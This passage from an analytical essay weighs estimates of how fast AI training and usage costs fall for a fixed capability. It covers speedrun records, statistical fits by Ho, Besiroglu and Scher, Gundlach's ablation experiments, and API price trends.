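| AlexNet's accuracy, in operations | 2012: AlexNet | 2019: 1/44 of AlexNet's compute | 44x | 1.7x |
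| 93% on ImageNet, in dollars | 2017: over $1,000 | 2021: $5 | over 200x | 3.8x |
| GPT-2's CORE score, in operations | 2019: 9.6 × 10^20 | January 2026: 4 × 10^19 | 24x | 1.6x |
| GPT-2's CORE score, in dollars | 2019: $43,000 | March 2026: $48 | 900x | 2.6x |
| Smallest GPT-2, in time on eight H100s | May 2024: 45 minutes | March 2026: 1.43 minutes | 31x | 6.6x |

Comparisons that count only computing and span seven years or more give similar rates, from 1.5x to 1.8x a year. The dollar rates are higher because they also include cheaper hardware and better use of it, but they are still lower than the 4.47x a year in the worked example. At the GPT-2 rate of 2.6x, matching a $100 million system after three years would cost $5.7 million, compared with $1.1 million at 4.47x.

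Several things push these rates up. Everyone who repeats an old task knows the target in advance. OpenAI could not have tuned GPT-2 for CORE, because the metric did not exist in 2019, while nanochat's contributors keep a change if it helps the model reach the target CORE score sooner. Contests also reward very specific tricks. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes that saved a second or a second and a half each. Volunteers can afford to test thousands of such ideas at 57 cents a run, but nobody can do that with runs costing $100 million. The speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. However, Gundlach finds that the gains appear similar, only slightly smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters, though that is still a tiny model by current standards.

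The bills also leave out the cost of finding the ideas that worked. METR points out that the records contain only those ideas, not how many other attempts failed or how much computing the failures used.

The choice of tasks may also bias these figures upward. People notice tasks like mixed integer programming or chess after the progress has happened, and a contest that stops producing records soon loses its contributors. A task that cost as much in 2026 as in 2016 would probably not have a leaderboard. The average improvement across all AI tasks could therefore be lower than any in the table, but the size of the difference is unknown.

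The table may, however, understate how fast costs are falling for larger models. A re-run has to be cheap enough for somebody to try, so the old tasks in the table are small by modern standards. METR notes evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable improvements save more as models get larger. If so, the cost of matching GPT-4 could be falling considerably faster than the cost of matching GPT-2.

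## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Retraining a model the size of GPT-4 costs far too much for a speedrun, so efficiency estimates for large models mostly come from comparing systems that different developers built at different times. Because these systems differ in size, data and methods at once, researchers fit an equation to dozens or hundreds of published results to separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of a later date. They count the effect of the later date as algorithmic progress.

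### Calendar time as an input

The threefold yearly rate in the worked example comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The starting point is a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let calendar time multiply both inputs:

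effective N = N × e^(g_N × years) and effective D = D × e^(g_D × years)

With these in place of N and D, a 2022 model behaves like a larger 2020 model trained on more text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a fixed error falls by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year. If a year of progress makes each parameter as effective as 1.4 old ones and each token as effective as 1.9, a developer needs about 2.7 times less compute (1.4 × 1.9) to reach the same error.

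To estimate the growth rates, Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models had enough published detail to use. The researchers tried some 90 versions of the equation and tested each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the equation, the required compute halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.7x a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2–6x, based on a 2024 study. But the 95% interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the form of the equation. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-fitting versions, the median was similar, at 7.8 months, and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x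 a year.

The main difficulty is that newer models are usually bigger as well as better designed, so the data contain few clean comparisons between old and new methods at the same size. The equation also can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text. Ho and colleagues point out that their trend implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Savings that grow with model size may explain this gap, since the controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest total gains of perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 operations.

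Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold, so Ho and colleagues credit more of the improvement to scale than to algorithms. They average over every possible order of the improvements, so their split doesn't depend on the order, unlike the chess one. They attribute 60–95% of the gain in performance to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms.

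Two of the same researchers had earlier tried a similar method on image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, model a classifier's ImageNet accuracy as a function of effective compute and effective data. Their fitted equation for effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One year therefore adds as much to C as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Their headline estimate is slightly lower, with the compute needed halving every nine months, or falling 2.5x a year. The interval of 4 to 25 months corresponds to 8x to 1.4x a year. They found no clear sign that newer methods also needed fewer images.

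This is faster than the 1.7x a year that Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got from matching AlexNet on the same benchmark. Erdil and Besiroglu think the choice of target explains much of the difference. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so the new method appears to save little, but a hard target might take the old method far more compute or be out of its reach, which makes the saving look very large. They calculate that the AlexNet-style estimate could change by around a factor of ten depending on the target. Fitting a curve to all the models avoids choosing a target, but the estimate then depends on the shape of the curve.

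### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Prediction error is a poor guide to what modern chatbots can do, and any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the sets of tests overlap, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.)

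The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, since differences within a family should come from compute alone. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

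The 6x depends heavily on k, which sits in the denominator of an exponent:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7x | 1.1–6.5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

The range of 1x to 50x comes from the three Llama rows. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate in the top row uses far more data but is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted across all of them includes some of the gain from better methods. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date has the same problem and gives 20x. Nearly the same data can therefore support a central estimate of 2.7x or 20x, and I would not put much weight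 on the 6x in between.

Comparing two models directly can give a very wrong estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year, which is far more than actually occurred. OpenAI was probably already more efficient than xAI, in which case the comparison mostly measures the gap between the two companies.

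*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own techniques change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61x. Improvements shared by all developers reduced that compute by only 7.5x while frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. If frontier compute grew 5x a year, this took a little over five years, and the shared improvements reduced the compute needed by about 1.5x a year.

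Ho and colleagues tried direct comparison more systematically, by tracking the least compute any model had used to reach each of ten narrow bands of capability. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They put these results in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable.

### Catch-up progress since 2023

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers that kind of direct comparison the most sensible approach. In December 2025 he estimated that catch-up progress since 2023 had been 16x to 60x a year.

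He took training compute mainly from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmark scores. He set thresholds every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he started with the first model to reach it, then kept only models that reached it with less compute than any before them. He fitted a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that threshold fell. The median estimate is a 16x reduction per year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds he trusted is 57x per year, which he rounds to 60x.

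Each line has at most eight models on it, and some have only two or three. The line for 20 points starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, and falls 8.6x a year. The line for 25 points starts 16 months later with Llama 3.1-405B, which cost more to train than GPT-4, and falls 210x a year. Both lines end in July 2025. The second covers a similar drop in less than half the time, mainly because no model in the data had reached 25 points before Llama 3.1-405B.

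The steepest line, for a score of 45 points, falls 30,000x a year. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. Without that threshold, the weighted average drops from 57x to about 25x, while the median of 16x barely changes, so the median is the more robust of his two figures.

One critic blamed the high result on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the method unreliable because the individual results varied so much. Even the results based on only the most trustworthy compute estimates range from 1.2x to 19,400x a year. Scher replied that the spread makes any particular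 number doubtful, but that most of the results are well above 3x. His overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Scher and the critic disagreed much less in their concrete forecasts than in their argument. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with 20 times less compute, and the critic predicted 13 times less. Checking these forecasts requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because its tests change. The critic agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress, but expected even a correct forecast to overstate that progress.

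### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimates catch-up progress, whereas *frontier progress* is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would have required someone in 2012 to train an enormous model with the methods of the time, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can learn from an existing system.

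The 2024 and 2025 estimates also cover different periods and stages of training. The 2.7x rate is based on data up to 2023 and covers only *pre-training*, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's data also include later stages, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. So rates of 3x for pre-training and 10x or more for catch-up as a whole could both be correct.

Distillation is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 analysis because the compute of the final run doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Scher kept them, arguing that later developers will normally have earlier models to learn from. That isn't always true, since developers can cut off a competitor's access, but his choice seems right to me for catch-up progress. Adding the distilled models to the 2025 analysis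 only changed the estimate from 6x to 5x. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, so the supposedly undistilled group may also contain some distilled models.

Later models may also do well partly because developers trained them for the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which large developers publish results with those on which they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With k at 0.168, though, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of compute, so even a modest effect would matter.

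Scher's index has a related bias. It gives a lot of weight to recent tests of software tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, so older models look weaker than they did at release. He replies that people will care about the tasks of their own time rather than those of two years earlier. That is a reasonable argument when predicting the cost of a useful model, but less so when estimating the cost of matching GPT-4.

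Errors in the compute figures affect Scher's estimate more than they would affect a method that fits all the models together. He selects the model with the lowest compute at each capability level, and a model is more likely to be selected if its compute has been underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave around 200x a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which he then corrected. Missing models can also skew the estimate. OpenAI's o1, for example, has no good public compute estimate. If it used less compute than Grok 3, as seems plausible, including it would have started the 45-point line lower and made it less steep.

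Finally, newer models can do more of their computing when they answer questions. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model took about one-eleventh as much compute to train and scored higher, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher considers most realistic, running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older one.

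Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risks, because using a model for a dangerous task would be cheap either way. The critic replied that the cost of running a model does matter for ordinary economic work. I agree with the critic about cost, since a company with millions of users would quickly spend what it had saved on training. The price of reaching a given benchmark score includes this extra computing, and it has fallen more slowly than Scher's training estimates, which he counts as mild evidence against those estimates.

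### A GPT-4-level model three years later

People who use these estimates get very different rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four of them, including the two for pre-training and image recognition above, and gets 2.5x a year, with half the weight on an estimate based on prices. In his model of AI research, uncertainty about this rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs together. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x for the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. At the upper end, a legal threshold based on training compute would be out of date within months.

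The table applies several rates to GPT-4's final training run, which cost about $40 million in amortized hardware and energy. The last column also includes an assumed 1.49x annual improvement in hardware price-performance.

| Yearly fall in compute | Total fall over three years | Cost with better algorithms only | Cost with better hardware too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27x | $1.5 million | $450,000 |
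| 6x | 216x | $185,000 | $56,000 |
| 8.6x (Scher's 20-point line) | 635x | $63,000 | $19,000 |
| 60x | 216,000x | $185 | $56 |

Scher's 60x a year is an average over many capability levels, most of which models first reached after GPT-4, so it should not be applied to GPT-4 for three years. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in March 2026, three years after its release, would have cost almost the same as matching GPT-2, and the record cost of beating GPT-2 was then $48. That is very hard to believe, and Scher's own line for the threshold just below GPT-4's score gives 8.6x a year.

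The cost still varies by a factor of more than 20, from $450,000 at 3x to $19,000 at 8.6x. A small company could afford either, but a hobbyist could afford only the lower figure. Some of the efficient models used to estimate that figure may have been trained on the outputs of much larger models, and the $19,000 doesn't include the cost of training the larger ones.

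## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Comparing models from different developers shows that later ones need less training compute, but not which changes reduced it. To isolate the effect of one change, researchers train two models that are identical except for one component and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same prediction error, or *loss*. The ratio is the component's *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old version needs 3 × 10^16 operations and the new one needs 10^16, the gain is 3x. An *ablation* tests a component by removing it from a working model.

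The most detailed study of this kind is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold saving that the earlier statistical trend implied.

### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small *Transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models, which uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Their model had 3.6 million parameters, about 1/34 as many as the smallest GPT-2. They replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

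| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67x or 1.87x (the paper gives both) |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

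None of these changes halves the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an innovation usually report larger gains from it than later papers do.

The gains from individual changes also don't simply multiply. The separate results for four of the changes implied a combined gain of 3.55x, but undoing all four at once to make a "Retro" Transformer showed a gain of only 1.33x. One explanation is that an old part may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so testing changes one at a time exaggerates their value. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7x.

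### Gains that grow with scale

Before the Transformer, the leading language models were *LSTMs*, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. For each design they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer (with A = 86.2) and 0.067 for the LSTM (with A = 39.7).

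These constants are enough to work out the saving at any scale. Setting the two losses equal gives

LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute = (39.7 ÷ 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × C^0.388

where C is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the saving by 10^0.388, or about 2.4.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Saving |
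|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6x |
| 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 90x |
| 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300x |
| 10^23 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 7,900x |

Every row compares the same two designs. At 10^15 operations the Transformer would seem a useful improvement, but at 10^23 an LSTM would need more compute than was used to train Grok 4 to match it. If the two exponents had been equal, the saving would have been the same in every row. This is roughly true of the Retro Transformer, whose exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern Transformer's.

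The other scale-dependent gain came from changing how additional compute is divided between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used published equations to calculate the gain, without training any models. Their formula gives a compute reduction of only 1.2x at 10^20 operations but about 7x at 10^23.

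Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23x a year. This includes a 2x gain for mixture-of-experts designs, which they took from other studies. A factor of about three remains unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 2,700x and everything else about 2.6x. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up close to 90% of the gain.

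The total is given to three significant figures but is much less certain than that. The same paper's sensitivity analysis uses 3,360x as its central figure, with a range from 485x to 35,860x when the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is made 25% smaller or larger and the losses at 10^16 operations are kept as measured. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the statistical studies, finds the argument for scale dependence persuasive but objects that the experiments stop at 10^18 operations while the conclusions extend to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more. He puts the LSTM runs below 10^17 operations. Gundlach and colleagues report a 26x advantage for the Transformer at a loss of 4.4, but even that figure seems to be partly an extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 operations to reach that loss.

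Tuning also matters, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating training data raised the loss by only 2% to 4%, but the worst case at the largest scale wasted about a third of the compute. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their own curve, the same drop would take about eight times the compute, which equals the Transformer's entire advantage at small scale. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so a better recipe could exist that would narrow the gap or change the slope.

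### What a small developer gained

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the same study to compare two developers. The first kept up with the largest training runs from 2017 to 2025, and its methods became 21,400 times more efficient than an LSTM. The second stayed at 10^18 operations throughout, and its methods became 155 times more efficient. The required compute halved about every 7 months for the first and every 13 months for the second, which equals efficiency gains of 3.3x and 1.9x a year.

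Even 1.9x overstates the second developer's gains, because most of the 155x came from a single switch to Transformers. If the developer had already made that switch by 2018, only the later changes would have helped. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.33x from those changes, which rises to roughly 2.7x with the assumed gain from mixture of experts. A 2.7x gain would save only about 15% a year.

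This estimate is probably too low. The 31-fold speedup in the nanoGPT contest came partly from inventions that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as the Muon optimizer, and partly from better use of the chips, which saves time but not operations. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have made training perhaps 10x more efficient. This evidence would fit a gain of 3x to 10x for a small developer, far less than the headline rate implies over the same period. Epoch AI likewise expects scale-dependent innovations to help companies with a lot of compute more than those with less.

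The result also affects how the headline rate applies to the cost of a fixed capability. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so a developer who matches it today saves nothing from the switch away from LSTMs, which is the largest part of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues make a related point with a hypothetical developer who invents nothing and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The model's efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

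In their 2025 statistical study, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that savings might grow faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this and assumed a single rate.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had drawn a similar distinction a few months before Gundlach and colleagues. A *compute-independent* innovation helps about equally at every scale, while a *compute-dependent* one helps little, or even hurts, until the model is large. Using figures from published papers, they put the Transformer's gain at 20x to 50x and that of mixture of experts at 7x to 11x, and class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent examples are smaller, such as rotary encoding at 1.7x. (How much computing it took to discover each innovation is a separate question, which *Compute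 Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) investigates.)

They then tested several innovations on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss.

| Innovation | Classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
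|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| These two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The bottom two rows improve with model size, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their framework. But neither innovation shows a benefit at either size. The two values for the larger model are also doubtful, because both innovations reached a lower loss than the baseline at that size, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1x.

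The supposedly compute-independent innovations also seem to depend on compute, since their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Stopping training early may explain some of this drop. A full-size run needs about 600,000 steps, and an innovation that mainly speeds up the start of training will look better after 50,000 steps than at the end. The combined gains are close to the product of the individual gains, unlike those of the Retro Transformer, so how strongly innovations interact probably depends on which ones researchers combine.

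Counting operations can miss efficiency gains. FlashAttention saves almost no operations because it changes how a chip moves data during attention, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Other innovations keep training stable or make it possible to spread a run across thousands of chips. These may have little measurable effect in a small experiment, even if a frontier run would fail without them.

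Mixture of experts may be more scale-dependent than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20x at 10^20. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a newer design whose advantage also grew over three increasing compute budgets, while several common additions gave little or no improvement over the same strong baseline.

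### Data and later stages of training

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so their experiments didn't measure the effect of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment designed to measure that effect. The experiment paired seven model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. Because loss on different texts isn't comparable, the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

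At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12x gain, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7x. Changing both gave about 15x over the six years, well short of the 44x that the separate gains would give if they multiplied. That is 1.57x a year, almost the same as the 1.6x a year by which the operations needed to match GPT-2 have fallen. The experimenters still describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores at one compute budget, but independence in scores evidently doesn't guarantee that compute savings multiply.

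The 12x figure depends on which benchmarks are used. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older text from Reddit links, probably because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English web pages. Filtering may also help less at larger scale, because a large model can learn from more text of mixed quality than a small one can, and it needs so much text that heavy filtering would mean repeating the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved results at low compute but worsened them when compute was high enough.

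Data can also affect the scaling exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on artificial text of varying complexity and found that the exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. Gundlach and colleagues might therefore have found a different gap between the LSTM and the Transformer if they had used different text.

Post-training, which includes instruction following and reinforcement learning, is the largest omission. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which is more than all the small changes in their ablations combined. The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because developers can only reward a model when it succeeds, and very small models rarely do. According to Forethought, nobody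 has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

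## Market prices: the falling cost of using a given capability

Controlled experiments have to use small models, but developers publish prices for their largest ones. Businesses usually use a model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and receive an answer, and they pay by the token. Researchers can now use several years of price lists to track the cost of getting a given benchmark score.

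### What a price can show about costs

The price of using a capability depends on four things:

price of a task = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Better hardware lowers the cost per operation, and a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. Training costs affect prices only through the markup, because a developer hopes to recover them from customers. Prices can therefore fall even when training costs have not changed. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a small model called GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models. Soon afterwards, with Luna already trained, OpenAI announced large price cuts for its smaller models, as the newsletter Latent Space reports.

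Markups can be large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times its cost of revenue. If competitors had forced it to charge only that cost, its prices would have fallen by about 85% without any technical progress. Conversely, a company that sells below cost may have to raise its prices even while its technology improves. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may leave list prices far from cost.

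Prices of open-weight models are better evidence, because any hosting company can run such a model and undercut a rival that charges too much. Even then, one can infer little about training costs from a lower price without knowing how the developer made the model cheaper to run. Suppose a new model matches an old one with a third of the parameters. If the developer trained it on a third as much text, the training run took a ninth of the compute. If the developer trained it on three times as much text, the run took as much compute as the old one, even though the new model is cheaper to use.

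### Token prices and task prices

Many published figures give the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of about 19 per year.

Epoch AI made a broader estimate in 2025, using the cheapest model that reached each of several benchmark scores. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell by more than 10x between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu gives the yearly drop as 9x to 900x, depending on which benchmark score is the target.

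Price per token is also an incomplete measure, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Reasoning models and agents need by far the most. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever* gives rough figures of 50 to 500 tokens for a simple chatbot answer, 20,000 to over 100,000 for complex code, and 100,000 to over a million for an agent's work.

Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for chatbot answers of 500 tokens, or half a cent each. Later it pays $1 per million for an agent that uses 500,000 tokens per job, or 50 cents. The token price has fallen tenfold, but each job costs 100 times as much as a chatbot answer did because it uses 1,000 times as many tokens. The higher bill doesn't mean that the chatbot answer has become more expensive. AI bills at software companies often rise because the companies are buying bigger jobs. The head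 of Notion, which makes productivity software, told Mint that about 10 percentage points of its profit margin, once around 90%, now go to AI companies.

To price a fixed capability, researchers need the number of tokens each model uses to get the same result. One comparison that accounts for this covers 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The cost of a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, a 64-fold fall per year, though other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give 33-fold to 146-fold. The comparison applies mid-2025 prices to earlier dates, which could bias the result if hosting companies have changed their prices since those dates.

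### The Price of Progress

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculate the full cost of running a benchmark. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from Artificial Analysis web pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests.

The study covers three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). GPQA has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench has only 21 prices for 19 models.

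For each benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

where logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 75% to 90% counts as much as going from 50% to 75%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the price changes each year when the score stays the same, and the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂).

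The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer who cared only about score and price would have had no reason to choose it. The brackets contain 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4–11.5x) | 4.6x | 3.8x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3–25.9x) | 4.7x | 7.0x |
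| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7–32x) | Too few models | 1.6x |

The headline estimate of a 5x to 10x price decline per year comes from the first column. The interval for SWE-bench includes 1x, so those data are consistent with no decline. The filter also biases the estimates towards a steep decline, because a later model can stay in the sample only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones. The filter is still sensible for tracking the lowest price of a given result, but buyers who need speed or some other ability will not see the same savings.

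Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a slower decline than Epoch AI did: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, leave out the first years of the market, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate they found also depends on the score, with prices falling 31x a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7x a year in the lowest.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

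Gundlach and colleagues use the open-weight rates to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. The next step is to remove the effect of cheaper hardware:

algorithmic part = yearly fall for open-weight models ÷ yearly gain from hardware

They divide by 1.43, which leaves an algorithmic part of 3.2x a year on GPQA and 3.3x on the mock AIME. The divisor assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the Epoch AI page they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. That would mean dividing by 1.3, which would give about 3.5x on GPQA. The 1.49x rate from the first section would give 3.1x, so the choice of hardware rate doesn't matter much.

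The choice of models affects the result more. Across all open-weight models, not only the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year. That is less than the assumed gain from hardware, so the calculation shows no algorithmic progress on this sample. Many of those models were probably not meant to answer science questions as cheaply as possible.

The part of the price decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition is also uncertain. They assume that prices fell faster for proprietary models than for open-weight ones because margins shrank. In the table, the rate for all best-value models is 1.2 times the open-weight rate on GPQA and 2.5 times on the mock AIME. Some of that difference could instead come from efficiency gains that proprietary developers kept secret.

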